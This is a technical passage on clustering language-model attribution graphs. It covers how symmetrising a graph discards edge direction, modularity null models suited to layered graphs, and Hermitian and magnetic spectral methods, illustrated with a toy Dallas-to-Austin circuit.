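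On HaluEval, the capacity measures scored between 0.66 and 0.79, and G scored between 0.54 and 0.65, in five recent decoder-only models (which read from left to right, like nearly all current language models), including Llama 3.1 8B. In a separate test on older and smaller models, adding G to the capacity measures gave a statistically clear improvement in 5 of 15 combinations of model and benchmark. The average gain was 0.012.

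The experiment can't show whether direction matters, because none of its three measures includes direction. It compares capacity with the amount of asymmetry, which in left-to-right models has little to do with the text. A token can't attend to later tokens, which forces asymmetry on every head that attends beyond the current token, and many heads also put a large share of their attention on the first token regardless of what it is. Dahlem and colleagues briefly report an exploratory score that includes the sign of K. It added some signal where the content of the text strongly directed attention, but it didn't work as a general detector.

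### Layer labels restore the direction

Unlike directed networks in general, an attribution graph can be recovered after symmetrisation if the layer of each node is known, because every edge runs from an earlier layer to a later one. When the nodes are sorted by layer, the part of A + Aᵀ above the diagonal is A, with every weight and sign intact.

Dahlem and colleagues allow for something similar in attention. Their theorem covers eigenvalues and singular values, but an eigenvector has an entry for each token, and a statistic that depends on the tokens' order or roles can differ between M and Mᵀ.

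If the nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks, a head can feed the MLP block in its own layer, so the labels have to include the order of the blocks as well as the layer number to show the direction of an edge. Merging nodes is a bigger problem. A group containing Llama's Texas neurons from layers 6 and 21 could both send signal to a neuron in layer 12 and receive signal from it. Once an algorithm replaces the group with a single node and adds up the weights, the layers no longer show how much signal ran each way. Algorithms that merge groups in rounds will have this problem unless they also keep the original graph.

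Symmetrising the graph doesn't destroy the data if each node's layer label is kept. The loss occurs in the objective, the score that a clustering algorithm is designed to improve. Ordinary undirected modularity, for example, depends only on the symmetrised weights and the proposed groups, so storing the labels alongside the graph changes neither the score nor the groups the algorithm returns.

### What an undirected score mixes up

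The smallest example has three nodes, X, Y and Z, and two edges. The nodes can form a chain, in which X feeds Y and Y feeds Z. Y can also be a shared cause that feeds X and Z, or a shared effect that X and Z both feed. Symmetrisation turns all three graphs into X–Y–Z, but they behave differently under ablation. The table shows these differences for nodes that only pass on what they receive.

| Graph | Edges | Layers of X, Y, Z | Silencing X | Silencing Y |
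|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | X→Y, Y→Z | 1, 2, 3 | Silences Y and Z | Silences Z |
| Shared cause | Y→X, Y→Z | 2, 1, 2 | Affects no other node | Silences X and Z |
| Shared effect | X→Y, Z→Y | 1, 2, 1 | Halves the input to Y | Affects no other node |

An undirected score gives the group {X, Y} the same value in every row. In the chain, X and Y are consecutive steps in a pathway, and Z depends on both. In the shared-cause graph, they are a source and one of its two effects, and Z depends only on the source. An algorithm that uses the layer column can distinguish the three cases.

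Symmetrising a graph also hides whether a hub receives signals or sends them. A node with four neighbours may receive signals from all four, as Austin does in the toy circuit, or send signals to all four, as the marker that opens every text tends to do. Both become the same star in the symmetrised graph, even though silencing one neighbour of the receiving node removes only a quarter of its input, while silencing the sending node cuts off all four neighbours.

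Ignoring direction also makes sources and targets interchangeable, which is a particularly serious problem when grouping nodes by role. Suppose we measure the similarity of two nodes by dividing the number of neighbours they share by the square root of the product of their neighbour counts. In the symmetrised toy circuit, Dallas has two neighbours, T1 and T2, and Austin has those two and two others. Their similarity is 2/√8, or about 0.71. T1 and S1 share only Austin and score 0.5. By this measure, the circuit's input and output are more alike than two intermediate features that both feed the output. In the directed graph, Dallas and Austin have no source or target in common. Other kinds of symmetrisation, based on shared sources and shared targets, avoid this problem. *Towards Automated Semantic Grouping in Workflows for Multi-Disciplinary Analysis* (2021) describes one for workflow graphs,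 where an edge means that one tool's output is another's input.

How much is lost by ignoring direction depends on how groups are defined. The loss is smallest when they are defined by density. The pathway division of the toy circuit has the same edges inside its groups whichever way they point, and direction affects only the number of edges expected by chance. More is lost when groups are defined by flow. A walker that starts at Dallas can never reach the word "capital" in the directed circuit, but in the symmetrised circuit it can turn round at Austin and is at "capital" after four steps with probability 1/8. The walk therefore connects two inputs that have no influence on each other. The loss is greatest when groups are defined by role, because a role consists of what a node receives and what it sends, which an undirected graph does not distinguish.

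### A check on passive sentences

These consequences follow from the mathematics, but they don't show how often real results would change. Researchers who symmetrise attention graphs rarely repeat the analysis with direction included. *Geometry of Reason* (Noël, 2026) got good results from undirected graphs. It symmetrised the attention of seven models and could then tell valid from invalid mathematical proofs with 83 to 86% accuracy, where always guessing "invalid" would give about 57%. The study also tried three ways of normalising the graph, but all three start from the symmetrised weights.

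An earlier study, *Training-Free Spectral Fingerprints of Voice Processing in Transformers* (Noël, 2025), attempted a directed check. It compared how three models process active and passive sentences in 20 languages. For each layer, the study averaged the attention heads, symmetrised the result and formed the Laplacian, a matrix with each node's total edge weight on the diagonal and the negated edge weights elsewhere. The Laplacian's second-smallest eigenvalue is close to zero when the graph nearly splits into two pieces. In layers 2 to 5 of Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, this eigenvalue was lower for passive than for active sentences by 0.446 in English and 0.134 in French. In the other languages, it changed by about 0.02 at most.

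Noël then repeated the analysis with two directed versions of the Laplacian, one based on a random walk along the attention weights and the other the magnetic Laplacian, which records the direction of an edge as an angle. Ignoring direction seemed to have done no harm, because with both versions the difference between active and passive kept its sign, first peaked in the same layer, and stayed within 15% of the symmetrised value in size.

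The random-walk version is much weaker evidence than it looks. According to a footnote, Noël averaged this Laplacian with its own transpose before computing the eigenvalue. Each token's attention sums to 1, so the random-walk Laplacian is I − A, and averaging it with its transpose gives I − (A + Aᵀ)/2. The original analysis used D − (A + Aᵀ)/2, where D contains the total weights, so the two matrices differ only on the diagonal. Both analyses discarded direction before they were compared, so their close agreement is unsurprising.

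The magnetic version keeps direction but gives it little weight. Noël set the angle to 0.2 radians, and an angle of zero would give back the symmetrised graph. At 0.2, the part of a one-way edge that depends on its direction is about a fifth as large as the part that doesn't. The results were stable for angles between 0.1 and 0.5, but even at 0.5 the directional part is only about half as large as the other. A right angle (about 1.57 radians) would have been a much harder test, because it leaves only the directional part of a one-way edge. The check also covers only one eigenvalue of an attention graph, and two graphs with nearly the same eigenvalue can still divide into different groups.

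## Modularity and the null model for a layered graph

Modularity is the most common way to score groups by density. It is the share of edge weight that falls inside groups, minus the share that would fall there in a null model, which is a random graph that keeps some properties of the real one and scrambles the rest. The choice of null model matters a lot for a layered graph, because the standard ones contain edges that a transformer can't have.

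### The undirected and directed scores

Take an undirected graph with total edge weight m, and let kᵢ be the total weight of node i's edges. The standard null model cuts every edge in half and joins the halves at random, which gives an expected weight of kᵢkⱼ/2m between nodes i and j. Modularity is then

Q = (1/2m) Σ (Aᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/2m)

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of nodes in the same group. A group with internal weight e, whose members' totals add up to K, contributes e/m − (K/2m)².

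In the toy Dallas circuit, m is 8. The pathway division has six edges inside its groups, and the groups' totals are 6 and 10, so it scores 6/8 − (6/16)² − (10/16)² = 0.219. The role division has no internal edges and scores −0.219. (The matching digits are a coincidence.)

*Community structure in directed networks* (Leicht and Newman, 2007) uses a null model that preserves each node's outgoing and incoming totals separately. The expected weight from i to j becomes the outgoing total of i times the incoming total of j, divided by m. If one node mostly sends and another mostly receives, an edge from the receiver to the sender is less expected than the reverse, so it adds more to modularity. A group with outgoing total O and incoming total I contributes e/m − OI/m². The pathway division now scores 0.25 and the role division −0.125. *A Survey of Community Detection from an Operations Research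 Perspective* (2026) still gives this as the modularity for directed networks.

How much does direction add? Malliaros and Vazirgiannis give a formula linking the two scores, which simplifies to

Q(directed) = Q(undirected) + (1/4m²) Σ (O − I)²

with one term per group. The directed score is therefore never lower, and the bonus goes to groups that send much more than they receive, or the reverse. In a layered graph such groups tend to lie near the input or the output. Separating Austin from the rest of the toy circuit earns a bonus of 0.125, while the pathway division earns 0.031. So direction mostly tells the algorithm how deep a unit is, which the layer labels already do. If the edge weights come from the backward walk used for pruning, every feature receives as much as it sends, and a group made up only of features gets no bonus at all.

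Malliaros and Vazirgiannis also report Kim and colleagues' objection that the directed score doesn't properly distinguish the direction of edges. Whether two nodes share a group doesn't depend on which comes first, so reversing an edge changes the score only if it changes the nodes' incoming and outgoing totals.

Direction made a large difference in one of Leicht and Newman's tests. They placed edges at random among 32 nodes, then made the edges between two groups of 16 tend to point from the first group to the second. Clustering with the undirected score failed to recover the groups, while clustering with the directed score misplaced only one node. But in an attribution graph, all edges between two layers point the same way, so this signal would mainly separate early units from late ones. On a network of 1,225 political blogs, the two scores gave very similar groups. Their example closest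 to an attribution graph is a glossary in which an edge means that one term appears in another's definition, because good glossaries avoid circular definitions, which would be cycles in the graph. There, the directed score gave six groups that Leicht and Newman could match to topics, and the undirected score gave four, two of which were muddled.

### Louvain and Leiden

Finding the division with the highest modularity is computationally hard, so researchers use approximations. The most popular is the Louvain algorithm, which starts with every node in its own group. It visits the nodes one by one and moves each to the neighbouring group that raises modularity most, if any does. When no move helps, it turns each group into a single node, adds up the edge weights, and repeats the process on the smaller graph.

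On the toy circuit, moving T1 into Dallas's group at the start raises the undirected score by 0.094, and moving it into Austin's raises it by 0.063. Joining T1 to T2 would lower it by 0.031, but Louvain doesn't evaluate that move because no edge connects them.

Louvain sometimes returns a disconnected group because a node that linked its parts has moved to another group. Leiden, a later revision, adds a step that splits each group into well-connected parts before merging, and it guarantees that every group is connected. This guarantee makes Leiden unsuitable for finding role groups, because it can't return the two unlinked Texas features as a group on their own, whatever the null model.

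Both algorithms are fast, and researchers have run them on graphs from language models. They can also optimise the directed score. Leicht and Newman write this score using a matrix B of observed minus expected weights, and then use the symmetric matrix B + Bᵀ, which differs from the modularity matrix of the symmetrised graph. Software that accepts a custom matrix can optimise the score for any null model in the same way.

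### Edges that cannot exist

The standard null models allow edges within a layer and from later layers to earlier ones, neither of which a feed-forward graph can have. In the toy circuit, two of the directed null model's eight expected edges fall among the four middle-layer features.

The problem gets worse with depth. If a graph has K successive links between layers, all with equal total weight, the directed null model puts (K − 1)/(2K) of its weight on edges that run within a layer or backwards. This share is a quarter for the toy circuit and 48% for a 32-layer model in which each layer feeds only the next.

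The null model penalises groups within a layer and splits long pathways into pieces. A pathway's real edges increase in proportion to its length, but the number of pairs of units inside it increases with the square of its length, and the null model assigns some weight to nearly all of those pairs.

A better null fixes the total weight between each pair of layers. Suppose unit s in layer a sends weight x to layer b, unit t in layer b receives weight y from layer a, and the total from a to b is W. If the weight leaving s lands on the units of layer b in proportion to what each receives from layer a, then t gets a share y/W of it, and the expected weight from s to t is

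P(s→t) = xy/W

P is zero for pairs of units that can't be linked. In the toy circuit, W is 4 for each step. The pathway groups contain six edges where the null model predicts four, so their score is (6 − 4)/8 = 0.25. The role groups contain no edges and the null model predicts none, so their score is 0.

The table compares the three scores. It also includes a second graph, which has two separate pathways, each with ten units, one in every layer.

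| Graph and division | Undirected | Directed | Fixed layer pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas circuit, by pathway | 0.219 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Dallas circuit, by role | −0.219 | −0.125 | 0 |
| Two long pathways, each kept whole | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Two long pathways, each cut in half | 0.639 | 0.642 | 0.444 |

Cutting the long pathways in half gives a higher value on both standard scores than keeping them whole, even though no edge joins one pathway to the other and the middle of each pathway is no different from the rest. With the layered null model, keeping the pathways whole scores higher.

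The layered null only partly solves the problem for role groups. It removes the penalty for grouping the Texas pair, but grouping them doesn't raise the modularity score either, so an optimiser won't favour putting the two features together. *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks* (2017) avoids this problem by grouping the units of each layer according to their links with the adjacent layers.

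With two layers, the null is essentially the one Barber (2007) proposed in *Modularity and community detection in bipartite networks*. *Refinement for community structures of bipartite networks* (2021) points out that the ordinary null adds "meaningless negative values" for pairs that can't be linked, and optimises the corrected score with GenLouvain, a variant of Louvain. The same approach should work with more layers.

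### When edges skip layers

Fixing the weight between every pair of layers has a drawback for attribution graphs, which have many edges that skip layers. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs of layers, and after pruning, many of them may hold only a few edges. If a pair holds a single edge, x, y and W are all equal, so the null model predicts that edge's weight exactly and the edge adds nothing to modularity.

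*Random graph models for directed acyclic networks* (Karrer and Newman, 2009) presents a less restrictive null model, which fixes only the order of the nodes and each node's numbers of incoming and outgoing edges. Outgoing half-edges are joined to incoming ones at random wherever the order allows. Karrer and Newman argue that the order is the fundamental property of directed acyclic networks, and that the lack of cycles follows from it. Their examples of such networks include feed-forward neural networks.

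Speidel, Takaguchi and Masuda (2015), in *Community detection in directed acyclic graphs*, extend the model to layers of several nodes and build a modularity score on it. To get the expected weight, follow one incoming edge of t backwards. Let μ be the weight crossing the gap before t's layer. The edge comes from s in the previous layer with probability equal to s's outgoing total divided by μ. Otherwise it jumps over that layer, with probability λ/μ, where λ is the weight that does so, and the same choice arises one layer further back. Multiplying these probabilities by the incoming total of t gives

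P(s→t) = in(t) × out(s) × (product of λ over the layers between) / (product of μ over the gaps between)

When no edge skips a layer, λ is zero and the formula reduces to the null with fixed layer pairs.

Adding the shortcut that the toy circuit left out, an edge from Dallas straight to Austin, shows the difference. Austin now receives 5, Dallas sends 3, μ is 5 at both gaps, and λ is 1. Under Speidel and colleagues' null, the expected weight is 5 × 3 × 1/(5 × 5) = 0.6 from Dallas to Austin, and 0.4 from "capital" to Austin. The real edge has weight 1, which is 0.4 above expectation, so it favours putting Dallas and Austin together. With fixed layer pairs it would contribute nothing, because it is the only edge between those two layers. Speidel and colleagues' null therefore seems the better choice for a heavily pruned graph.

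However, their experiments suggest that the choice may hardly matter. They compared the three scores on two physics citation networks, a gene regulation network and the dominance hierarchies of five ant colonies. On both citation networks, a method that ignored direction found a division with a higher layered score than did the method designed to maximise that score. They conclude that using undirected methods on such graphs "may be practically innocuous".

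This is good evidence about scores but weaker evidence about groups. On one of the citation networks, only 28 to 34% of the pairs of papers that either of two methods grouped together were grouped together by both. Some of that disagreement is noise, since many different divisions can have nearly the same modularity. For a few of the ant colonies, though, the researchers could calculate the best divisions exactly. In one colony of 64 ants in eight layers, the best undirected and best layered divisions shared only 34% of their pairs, with layered scores of 0.352 and 0.361 respectively. In another colony, the two divisions were identical.

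There is also reason to expect a bigger effect in language models. The citation networks have around 4,000 layers, one for each publication date, with about eight papers in each, so very few pairs of papers share a layer. An attribution graph can have hundreds of units in a few dozen layers, so a much larger share of pairs can be in the same layer. However, the gene network has only five layers, and the undirected method did well there too.

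### Repairing Louvain in small neural networks

Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) ran into the problem in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*. They used reinforcement learning to train small networks to move an agent around a grid, for example to reach a goal while avoiding obstacles. Each policy network had two hidden layers of 32 neurons. A penalty on long connections during training pushed the networks toward sparse, local connections. In many of them, separate strands for different directions of movement were visible.

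Louvain, run on the weights, often split these strands, and few of its groups spanned the full depth of the network. It also tended to group neurons that receive the same input, because an input that feeds many neurons creates a dense patch within a single layer of weights. Soligo and colleagues attribute this to the null model's assumption that any two nodes can connect.

They kept the null model and added a repair step, which merges neighbouring groups for as long as this raises the sum of two measures:

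- Isolation is the weight inside a group divided by all the weight that touches it, averaged over groups.
- Correlation alignment is the adjusted Rand index between the division and a second one, which Louvain finds from correlations between the neurons' activations. Correlations can link neurons in any two layers, so this graph doesn't have the same gaps.

On average, the repair raised isolation from 0.72 to 0.89 (16.8 percentage points) and alignment from 0.31 to 0.65 (33.7 points). Soligo and colleagues judge the repair by the same two measures it directly maximises, so these gains are less impressive than they look. A version that leaves out the inputs at first and assigns them afterwards gained another 2.4 points of isolation but lost 1.6 points of alignment.

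The interventions are better evidence. When the researchers disabled one group in a three-dimensional grid by setting its parameters to a large negative value, forward and backward moves fell from 36% of all moves to 6%. Disabling either of the other two groups had a similar effect on a different axis. But the researchers intervened only on groups from the repaired method, so the results don't show that the original Louvain groups would have done worse. These networks are also tiny compared with a language model, and their training encouraged modules to form.

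### The resolution limit

Modularity has another weakness, unrelated to layers. Merging two groups raises the undirected score whenever the weight between them exceeds K₁K₂/2m, where K₁ and K₂ are the groups' total weighted degrees. As the rest of the graph grows, m increases and this threshold falls, so adding edges elsewhere can cause two small groups to merge. Network scientists call this the resolution limit.

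If two complete copies of the Dallas circuit are joined by one edge, each has a total degree of 17, so merging them raises undirected modularity when 289/2m is below 1. This holds in any graph with at least 145 edges, which includes most attribution graphs. Directed modularity has practically the same limit, and the layered null doesn't remove it, because the layer-pair totals also grow with the graph.

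A common remedy is to multiply the null term by a resolution parameter, where higher values give smaller groups. The Constant Potts Model goes further and drops the null model. A group with n nodes and internal weight e scores

e − γn(n − 1)/2

where γ is a density threshold set by the user. Two groups merge only if the density of links between them is above γ. This depends on nothing else in the graph, so there is no resolution limit.

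The user still has to choose γ, and the formula still subtracts γ for pairs that can't be linked. In the toy circuit, the pathway division scores 6 − 9γ and one big group scores 8 − 21γ, so γ must be above 1/6 to keep the pathways apart. A chain of ten units scores 9 − 45γ whole and 8 − 20γ cut in half, so γ must be below 1/25 to keep it whole, and no single value does both. Subtracting γ only for pairs in successive layers would fix this, since any value between 1/3 and 1 would then keep the toy pathways apart and the chain whole. This arithmetic doesn't show how the change would perform on a real attribution graph, where edges skip layers.

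### Whether there is anything to find

Louvain and Leiden return groups even from graphs with no real structure. *A clusterability test for directed graphs* (Guarracino, Miasnikof and colleagues, 2025) proposes a check to run first. The test picks a random sample of nodes, calculates how densely each one's neighbours are linked to one another, and compares the average with the density of the whole graph. If the average isn't significantly higher, clustering isn't worthwhile.

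With a sample of 1% of the nodes, the test found structure in at least 98% of runs on two kinds of artificial graph that had it, and in under 4% of runs on two kinds that didn't. Networks of Amazon products and Wikipedia links also passed every time. Guarracino and colleagues stress that passing is necessary but not sufficient for a graph to have meaningful clusters. Their version of the test ignores edge weights and directions.

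The test can't work on a strictly layered graph. A unit's neighbours are all in the layer before it or the layer after it, and without skip edges no two of them can be linked. The average local density is therefore zero, so the test would reject the two ten-unit pathways even though they are clearly separate. In a real attribution graph, skip edges make nonzero local density possible, but the test then mainly measures how often a skip edge joins the two ends of a two-step path.

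Randomised copies of the graph give a fairer comparison. Goñi, Corominas-Murtra and colleagues describe four ways to make them by rewiring edges in *Exploring the randomness of Directed Acyclic Networks* (2010). They prefer rewiring to formulas based on joining half-edges, because the assumptions behind those formulas fail in small or dense graphs. One of their methods picks two edges at random and swaps their targets, provided that both new edges respect the order of the nodes and neither already exists. The swap preserves each node's number of incoming and outgoing edges. For an attribution graph, one could allow a swap only when both edges run between the same two layers, which also preserves the number of edges between each pair of layers. If Louvain scores as highly on the rewired copies as on the original, its groups reflect little more than the layers and the nodes' edge counts.

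## Spectral clustering with complex numbers

Modularity scores a proposed division of a graph. Spectral clustering finds a division by giving every node a position in space and grouping nodes that lie close together. For an undirected graph, it computes the leading eigenvectors of the adjacency matrix or the Laplacian, usually k of them for k groups. A node's entries in these eigenvectors are its coordinates. The k-means algorithm then divides the nodes into k groups by repeatedly assigning each node to the nearest group centre and recalculating the centres. Using eigenvectors this way doesn't work on the directed adjacency matrix of a feed-forward graph, because its eigenvalues are all zero. Complex numbers can record direction in a matrix that still has useful eigenvalues.

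### The Hermitian adjacency matrix

Suppose an edge of weight w runs from u to v. The Hermitian adjacency matrix H has iw in row u, column v, and −iw in row v, column u. In terms of the ordinary adjacency matrix,

H = i(A − Aᵀ)

A Hermitian matrix stays the same if we transpose it and change the sign of every i. Like a symmetric matrix, it has real eigenvalues and eigenvectors at right angles. H keeps the part of A that symmetrisation discards. Because an attribution graph has no two-way edges, H preserves the weight and direction of every edge.

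*Hermitian matrices for clustering directed graphs* uses H², which has the same eigenvectors as H, to explain which nodes H groups together. In an unweighted graph, the entry of H² for two nodes is the number of sources and targets they share, minus the number of two-step paths between them. In the toy Dallas circuit, the entry is 2 for T1 and T2, 1 for T1 and S1, and −2 for Dallas and Austin. For Dallas and Austin, the square of the symmetrised matrix has +2 instead, so H is much better suited to grouping nodes by role.

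The clustering algorithm in the same paper keeps the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value. The non-zero eigenvalues of H come in pairs, such as 3 and −3, and the algorithm keeps both members of a pair. It uses these eigenvectors to build a real matrix of similarities between nodes, then runs k-means on the rows of that matrix. To find k groups, the paper recommends keeping k eigenvectors, or k − 1 if k is odd.

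The complex numbers are convenient but not necessary. In *Skew-Symmetric Adjacency Matrices for Clustering Directed Graphs*, Hayashi, Aksoy and Park (2022) get equally good groups from the singular vectors of the real matrix A − Aᵀ, using less memory and computation.

Inhibition is a more serious problem for attribution graphs. An edge of weight −1 from u to v puts −i in row u, column v, and so does an edge of weight +1 from v to u. H is therefore the same whether a unit suppresses a later one or is excited by it. Hayashi and colleagues describe a variant by Mohar that replaces i with (1 + i√3)/2, a rotation of 60 degrees instead of 90. Mohar chose this number for other reasons, but it would also give the two cases different entries. Without this variant, researchers have to drop the negative edges or take the absolute values of their weights.

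### Tests in which only direction matters

The 2019 paper tested its algorithm on random graphs with planted groups, known as directed stochastic block models. Any two nodes are linked with the same probability p, whether or not they are in the same group, so the groups can't be found from edge density or the number of edges at each node. Only the directions of the edges depend on the groups. In the cyclic version, an edge between one group and the next points forwards with probability 1 − η and backwards with probability η. All other edges are equally likely to point either way.

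On graphs with 5,000 nodes and five groups, the Hermitian method recovered the planted groups better than five other spectral methods, as measured by the adjusted Rand index (1 for perfect agreement, about 0 for chance). Every method failed when η was close to 0.3. The paper also proves a bound for the cyclic version with n nodes per group. If p is large enough, then with high probability the number of misplaced nodes is at most a constant times k⁴ log n / ((1 − 2η)² p).

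Real networks have no planted answer, so the paper scores pairs of groups by cut imbalance. If w(X, Y) is the weight running from group X to group Y, then

CI(X, Y) = | w(X, Y) / (w(X, Y) + w(Y, X)) − 1/2 |

The cut imbalance is 0 when equal weight runs each way between two groups and 1/2 when all of it runs one way. The migration data cover 3,107 US counties from 1995 to 2000. In the most imbalanced pair of groups, 68% of the migration ran in one direction, which gives a cut imbalance of 0.18. This migration was from places such as Virginia and the Carolinas to the New York area, Chicago and eastern Florida. On versions of the score that penalise small groups, the Hermitian method outperformed the other methods by a wide margin.

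In an attribution graph, by contrast, the layers already fix the directions of the edges. Any two linked groups that each lie within one layer get the maximum score of 1/2, even if their members were picked at random. The pathway division of the toy circuit also scores 1/2, because both edges between its groups run from a Texas feature to Austin. We want to learn from the presence and strength of links between units, but the block model makes both uninformative.

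In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation on Stochastic Blockmodels for Directed Graph Clustering*, Cucuringu, Dong and Zhang (2024) combine the presence and direction of edges in one matrix. They add a multiple of A + Aᵀ to a multiple of i(A − Aᵀ), plus a constant for every pair of nodes. They choose the multiples so that the leading eigenvector approximates the most likely division into two groups. Their method beat existing ones in most of their tests.

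However, their formulas don't solve the problem for feed-forward graphs. If density is uniform and η approaches zero, the most likely division has no backward edges between its groups and as many forward edges as possible. Cutting the toy circuit between two layers gives four forward edges between the groups, while dividing it by pathway gives only two. So even with statistically optimal weights, the method would cut across the pathways unless differences in density favored separating them.

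### The toy circuit again

The eigenvalues of the toy circuit's Hermitian matrix are √6, −√6, √2, −√2 and three zeros. The table gives the eigenvectors for √6 and √2, up to an overall scale. Those for −√6 and −√2 are the same with the sign of every i changed.

| Node | Level | Eigenvector for √6 | Eigenvector for √2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| capital | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| T1, T2 | 1 | −1.22i | −0.71i |
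| S1, S2 | 1 | −1.22i | 0.71i |
| Austin | 2 | −2 | 0 |

We can check the eigenvalue √6 using the first row of H, which belongs to Dallas. Dallas has edges to T1 and T2, so this row has two entries of i. Multiplying the row by the eigenvector gives 2 × i × (−1.22i) ≈ 2.45, which is √6 times Dallas's entry of 1 in the eigenvector.

The √6 eigenvector takes one value on both tokens, another on all four features and a third on Austin, so it separates the layers. Only the √2 eigenvector separates the pathways, giving Dallas and the Texas features the opposite sign to "capital" and the "say a capital" features.

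The algorithm's output therefore depends on the number of groups, k, that we request. With k = 3, it uses only the ±√6 pair and returns the three layers. With k = 5, it uses both pairs and returns exactly the role division, so the method can match the hand-made supernodes if we choose the right k.

The algorithm can't find the pathway division, because the similarity between nodes an odd number of levels apart is zero. Dallas is no closer to the Texas features than to the "say a capital" features. If we ask for four groups, the algorithm has to merge one pair of features with Dallas, "capital" or Austin, and all six choices are equally good. Ordinary spectral clustering of the symmetrised graph, using the two largest eigenvalues, does return the two pathways, and Austin fits either one.

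Direction contributes only a little to the role division. The symmetrised matrix gives the same five groups if we keep both members of each pair of eigenvalues. The only difference is that the similarity between a token and Austin is +1/3 with the symmetrised matrix and −1/3 with the Hermitian matrix. With four groups, the symmetrised matrix would merge a token with Austin.

### Why direction turns into depth

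The matching eigenvalues are no accident. The argument below is a derivation, not a finding that anyone has reported from a language model.

Suppose we can give each node u a level ℓ(u) such that every edge climbs exactly one level. Take an edge of weight w from u to v, so that ℓ(v) = ℓ(u) + 1. Its entry in H is iw. Multiply row u of H by i to the power ℓ(u), and divide column v by i to the power ℓ(v). The entry becomes

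iw × i^ℓ(u) / i^ℓ(v) = iw / i = w

The entry in the opposite position, −iw, becomes −iw × i = w in the same way. If Φ is the diagonal matrix with i^ℓ(u) for each node, then

Φ H Φ⁻¹ = A + Aᵀ

Matrices related like this always have the same eigenvalues, and their eigenvectors differ only by Φ. If x is an eigenvector of the symmetrised graph, dividing each node's entry by i to the power of its level gives an eigenvector of H. This rotates each entry by 90 degrees per level without changing its size.

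On such a graph, the Hermitian matrix contains only the symmetrised graph and the depth of each node. We already know much of this depth information from the transformer's layers. The phases also repeat every four levels, so nodes at levels 1 and 5 have the same phase. The derivation holds for any weights, including negative ones.

A node's level can differ from its layer because levels depend on whether the different routes between nodes have the same number of steps. An edge from layer 3 to layer 20 can go up just one level, provided every other route between the two nodes also has one step. Llama's Texas neurons in layers 6 and 21 could both be at level 1 if each received edges only from the tokens and sent edges only to the output.

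### Shortcuts keep the phases from cancelling

The smallest feed-forward graph whose path lengths don't match is the feed-forward loop, in which a feeds b, b feeds c, and a also feeds c directly. The path through b puts c two levels above a, but the direct edge puts it one level above. The entries of H along the loop from a to b to c and back to a multiply to i × i × (−i) = i. Levels can't absorb the phases here, because that would require the product to be 1.

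*Spectral Properties of Complex Unit Gain Graphs* (2011) calls a cycle neutral when the product of the edge weights around it is 1, where a cycle may run along edges in either direction. According to *On the spectrum of complex unit gain graph* (2019), the eigenvalues equal those of the underlying undirected graph if and only if every cycle is neutral. The feed-forward loop isn't neutral, and its Hermitian eigenvalues are √3, 0 and −√3, while the undirected triangle has 2, −1 and −1. Some shortcuts do form neutral cycles, such as a one-step shortcut past a five-step path, because i⁵ × (−i) = 1.

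The phases still put the nodes in order in the feed-forward loop. In the eigenvector for √3, the three entries have equal size and each is 60 degrees from the next, instead of the usual 90. This spacing is a compromise, because the shortcut from a to c pulls c closer to a.

The Dallas circuit in Claude has a shortcut of this kind. Adding an edge of weight 1 from Dallas to Austin in the toy circuit changes the Hermitian eigenvalues ±√6 to ±√7. In the symmetrised graph, the largest eigenvalue becomes 2.90 and the most negative becomes −2.29, so the two spectra no longer match. The pair at ±√2 remains and still separates the pathways. In the √7 eigenvector, Dallas turns 53 degrees away from "capital" towards the later levels, because it now has a shorter route to the output. Direction now adds information that the symmetrised graph lacks, mostly a better estimate of each node's distance from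 the output.

An informal count of three-node patterns in 99 attribution graphs from Neuronpedia suggests that feed-forward loops are widespread. The graphs had between 24 and 433 nodes and covered tasks from arithmetic to refusals. In all 99 graphs, the loops were more frequent than in 1,000 rewired copies of the same graph, by 25.7 standard deviations on average. The copies preserved the number of edges into and out of each node and kept every edge pointing towards later layers.

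The average of 25.7 overstates how distinctive the pattern is, since such scores grow with the size of the graph. The rewiring also doesn't seem to have preserved the number of edges between each pair of layers, so layering may explain some of the excess. But for the phases, what matters is that the loops are present, and exact cancellation must be rare in real attribution graphs. Cancellation could still be nearly exact, because the count ignored weights and a weak shortcut barely changes the eigenvectors.

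One strong loop in the Dallas graph from the count joins three features related to "capital" in layers 14, 15 and 16, and its shortcut from a to c is inhibitory. H encodes an inhibitory edge the same way as a reversed one, so this loop has the same representation as a true cycle from a to b to c and back to a.

### The magnetic Laplacian

The Hermitian matrix rotates every edge by 90 degrees, whereas the magnetic Laplacian has an adjustable angle θ. For a one-way edge of weight w from u to v, the Laplacian's off-diagonal entries are −(w/2)e^(iθ) and −(w/2)e^(−iθ). Each diagonal entry is half the total edge weight at the corresponding node.

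In *Directed Network Laplacians and Random Graph Models*, Gong, Higham and Zygalakis (2021) interpret the smallest eigenvalue as a measure of how poorly the nodes fit on a circle where each one-way edge should advance by an angle θ. The penalty for an edge grows with its weight and with how far its advance is from θ. The eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue approximates the placement with the lowest total penalty.

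Physicists first used the magnetic Laplacian to study charged particles in a magnetic field. Fanuel, Alaíz and Suykens introduced it to clustering in *Magnetic eigenmaps for community detection in directed networks* (2016), and already gave the general form of the phase-cancelling result. If every edge's direction comes from differences in a single "potential", the magnetic Laplacian has the same eigenvalues as the ordinary Laplacian of the symmetrised graph, and the phases of its lowest eigenvector show the potential. They propose grouping nodes with similar phases. In one example with three groups of ten nodes, links were as common within groups as between them, but 90% of the links between groups followed the flow, and the phases separated the groups clearly. The same method separated most adjectives from nouns in a network of adjacent words from *David Copperfield*, because adjectives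 tend to come before nouns in English.

In an attribution graph, the potential is depth, so grouping nodes by phase would roughly recover the layers. That would be a success by Fanuel and colleagues' criteria, but an interpretability researcher would learn nothing new from it.

Their other method looks for groups organised around directed cycles. It reweights each edge by how well its two ends agree after accounting for the edge's turn, then runs Louvain on the result. At θ = 90 degrees, it found the four one-way rings that directed modularity missed in the network that Rosvall and colleagues also use. A feed-forward graph has no directed cycles. If all its edges go up exactly one level, the two ends of every edge agree perfectly in the lowest eigenvector, and the method reduces to ordinary modularity on the symmetrised graph with all weights set to 1.

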